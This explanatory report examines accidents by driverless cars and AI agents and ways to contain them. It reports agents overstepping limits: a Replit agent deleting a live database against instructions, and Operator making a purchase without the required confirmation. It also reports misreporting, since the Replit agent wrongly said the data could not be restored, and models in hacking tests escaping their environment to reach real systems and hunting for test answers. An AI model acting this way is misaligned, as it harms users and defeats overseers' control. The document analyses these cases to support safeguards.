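Driverless cars remove the risk of driver complacency, but they also leave nobody on board to catch the car's mistakes. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. An engineering review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but a human driver would probably have realised that the woman might be under the car.

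When California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, it also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Regulators may therefore need access to a company's raw records as well as its account of an accident.

Many cars in a driverless fleet can also make the same mistake. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, by a former adviser to the US regulator, describes a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. The software estimated where the bus's rear was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected laser measurements of its actual position. In another incident, 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the remote centre and caused a huge traffic jam.

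Waymo's problems have mostly involved specific situations that its software handled badly. In May 2025, it recalled the software in 1,212 cars after minor collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers, though it had already updated the fleet by then. In December 2025, it issued another recall because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Austin's school district had kept recording violations after Waymo updated the software, so the first repair evidently had not fully worked. In January 2026, federal regulators opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

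These incidents are consistent with Waymo's low average crash rates, because a car can be safer than human drivers overall and still make a mistake near a school that almost no person would make.

There is less evidence about Tesla's driverless service, which is newer. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition, supported by three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed near schools. It lists no crashes, and NHTSA had not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

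### Accidents with agents

Accidents caused by agents have so far mostly led to lost data, lost money or compromised security. The harm a mistake can do depends heavily on the agent's permissions.

Rabanser and colleagues mention that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit, which lets people build software by describing what they want, deleted a live database. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur using it, had told it to make no changes without permission, but it still had the access to make them. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. The deletion would have been harmless if the agent had been working on a separate development copy of the database, and Replit announced that it would separate development databases from live ones. The case also shows why users should not rely on an agent to tell them whether its mistake can be undone.

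Rabanser and colleagues also mention an unauthorised purchase by Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser. In February 2025, the newspaper columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees. It had access to a shopping account with a saved payment card, and it skipped the confirmation that OpenAI intended it to request before a purchase. If the shopping site or card issuer had required Fowler's approval, the safeguard would not have depended on Operator asking for it. A spending limit would also have capped the loss from a more expensive mistake.

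The break-ins during hacking tests in July 2026, described in the previous section, are among the best-documented recent cases. The models had permission to attack targets inside a test environment, but they could also reach real systems. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* argues that the model's error is only one cause of such cases. The test environment also had a way out, nothing stopped the agent when it left, and the people running the test did not oversee it well enough. The paper recommends blocking all network connections except those to approved targets. That would have protected outside organisations even if the models had searched for a way to cheat.

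An AI system can cause an accident even if it is only allowed to produce text. A report Deloitte prepared for the Australian government contained references that did not exist and an invented court quotation. The harm from such errors depends on people accepting the text, so checking every reference before publication would have limited the harm.

Like the public lists of agents' failures, these cases don't include the number of tasks attempted, so we can't calculate an accident rate from them. If reported accidents double while use grows fourfold, the accident rate has halved. Similarly, without a count of the miles driven, Tesla's 13 fatal crashes are little evidence of how dangerous Autopilot is per mile.

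### Whether stronger models fail more randomly

Some researchers expect failures by more capable AI to look increasingly like industrial accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' errors are consistent, as they would be if a model kept pursuing the wrong goal, or vary from one attempt to the next. In most of their experiments, they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

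error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and a model whose errors come entirely from variation scores 1.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer tasks tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

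Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

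Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause accidents through unpredictable behaviour than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. But their measure, incoherence, is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while random errors become rarer. For example, if bias² falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance halves from 0.10 to 0.05, incoherence doubles from 25% to 50%.

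The study also used tasks with clear targets, and the researchers believe none of the training objectives was meaningfully wrong. They warn that when developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could become the main kind as models improve. The break-in at Hugging Face seems closer to this kind of error, because the models searched persistently for the answers to a test. The study is therefore weak evidence that serious accidents will mostly be random.

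The results also seem to conflict with METR's tests of GPT-5, where most failures on two-hour tasks were on tasks the model never completed. Different scoring methods may partly explain the conflict. For software repairs, Hägele and colleagues recorded which individual checks each attempt passed, so a model that always failed a task, but in different ways, would count as partly incoherent. METR's pass-or-fail scores would show only that it always failed.

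Random errors are harder to supervise, because catching them takes constant attention, which people are bad at sustaining. Averaging ten attempts cuts variance to about a tenth, but as Hägele and colleagues point out, this is often impractical for actions in the real world. A user can compare ten drafts of a database command before running one, but can't run all ten and then choose the best result.

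### Limited permissions, undo and staged release

Developers can keep many accidents small without making agents more reliable. In the earlier example, 200 payments a month go wrong without anyone noticing. If the agent can pay at most $50 at a time, the company loses at most $10,000 a month, whereas it could lose up to $1 million with a $5,000 limit. Such limits work without anyone watching, so they are especially useful where people supervise badly.

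*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends defining an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account. A separate program that the agent cannot change should check each action before it takes effect. The program's response can become stricter as the possible damage grows, from recording the action to pausing the agent, asking a person or blocking the action. Asking people only about rare, potentially damaging actions would make them less likely to approve requests out of habit.

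Undoing a mistake works only if someone notices it while there is still a good version to restore. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can compensate for a growing fault, hiding it until it is beyond control, and wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". For example, an agent that finds a missing sales figure should stop and report it instead of filling the gap with an estimate.

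Staged release means giving a new system to a few users before everyone else. Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin in September 2026 and planned to expand gradually, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Staged release can catch common faults before they affect many users, but it will miss most rare ones. Suppose an agent has a fault that affects 1 task in 100,000. A trial of 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but full release at 10 million tasks a month would produce about 100 failures a month.

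The three measures together should keep most accidents in ordinary office work small. The main danger is that companies will relax them as agents improve. Every restriction prevents some useful work, since an agent that cannot change the live database cannot repair it, and a long run without accidents makes the restriction look unnecessary. Uber removed safeguards in much the same way before the crash in Tempe, and restored the second employee and Volvo's emergency braking only afterwards.

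These measures are also less useful where a single action can do great damage within seconds, as in controlling an industrial plant. Bainbridge proposed that the automatic response in such cases must be reliable, whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the system if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.
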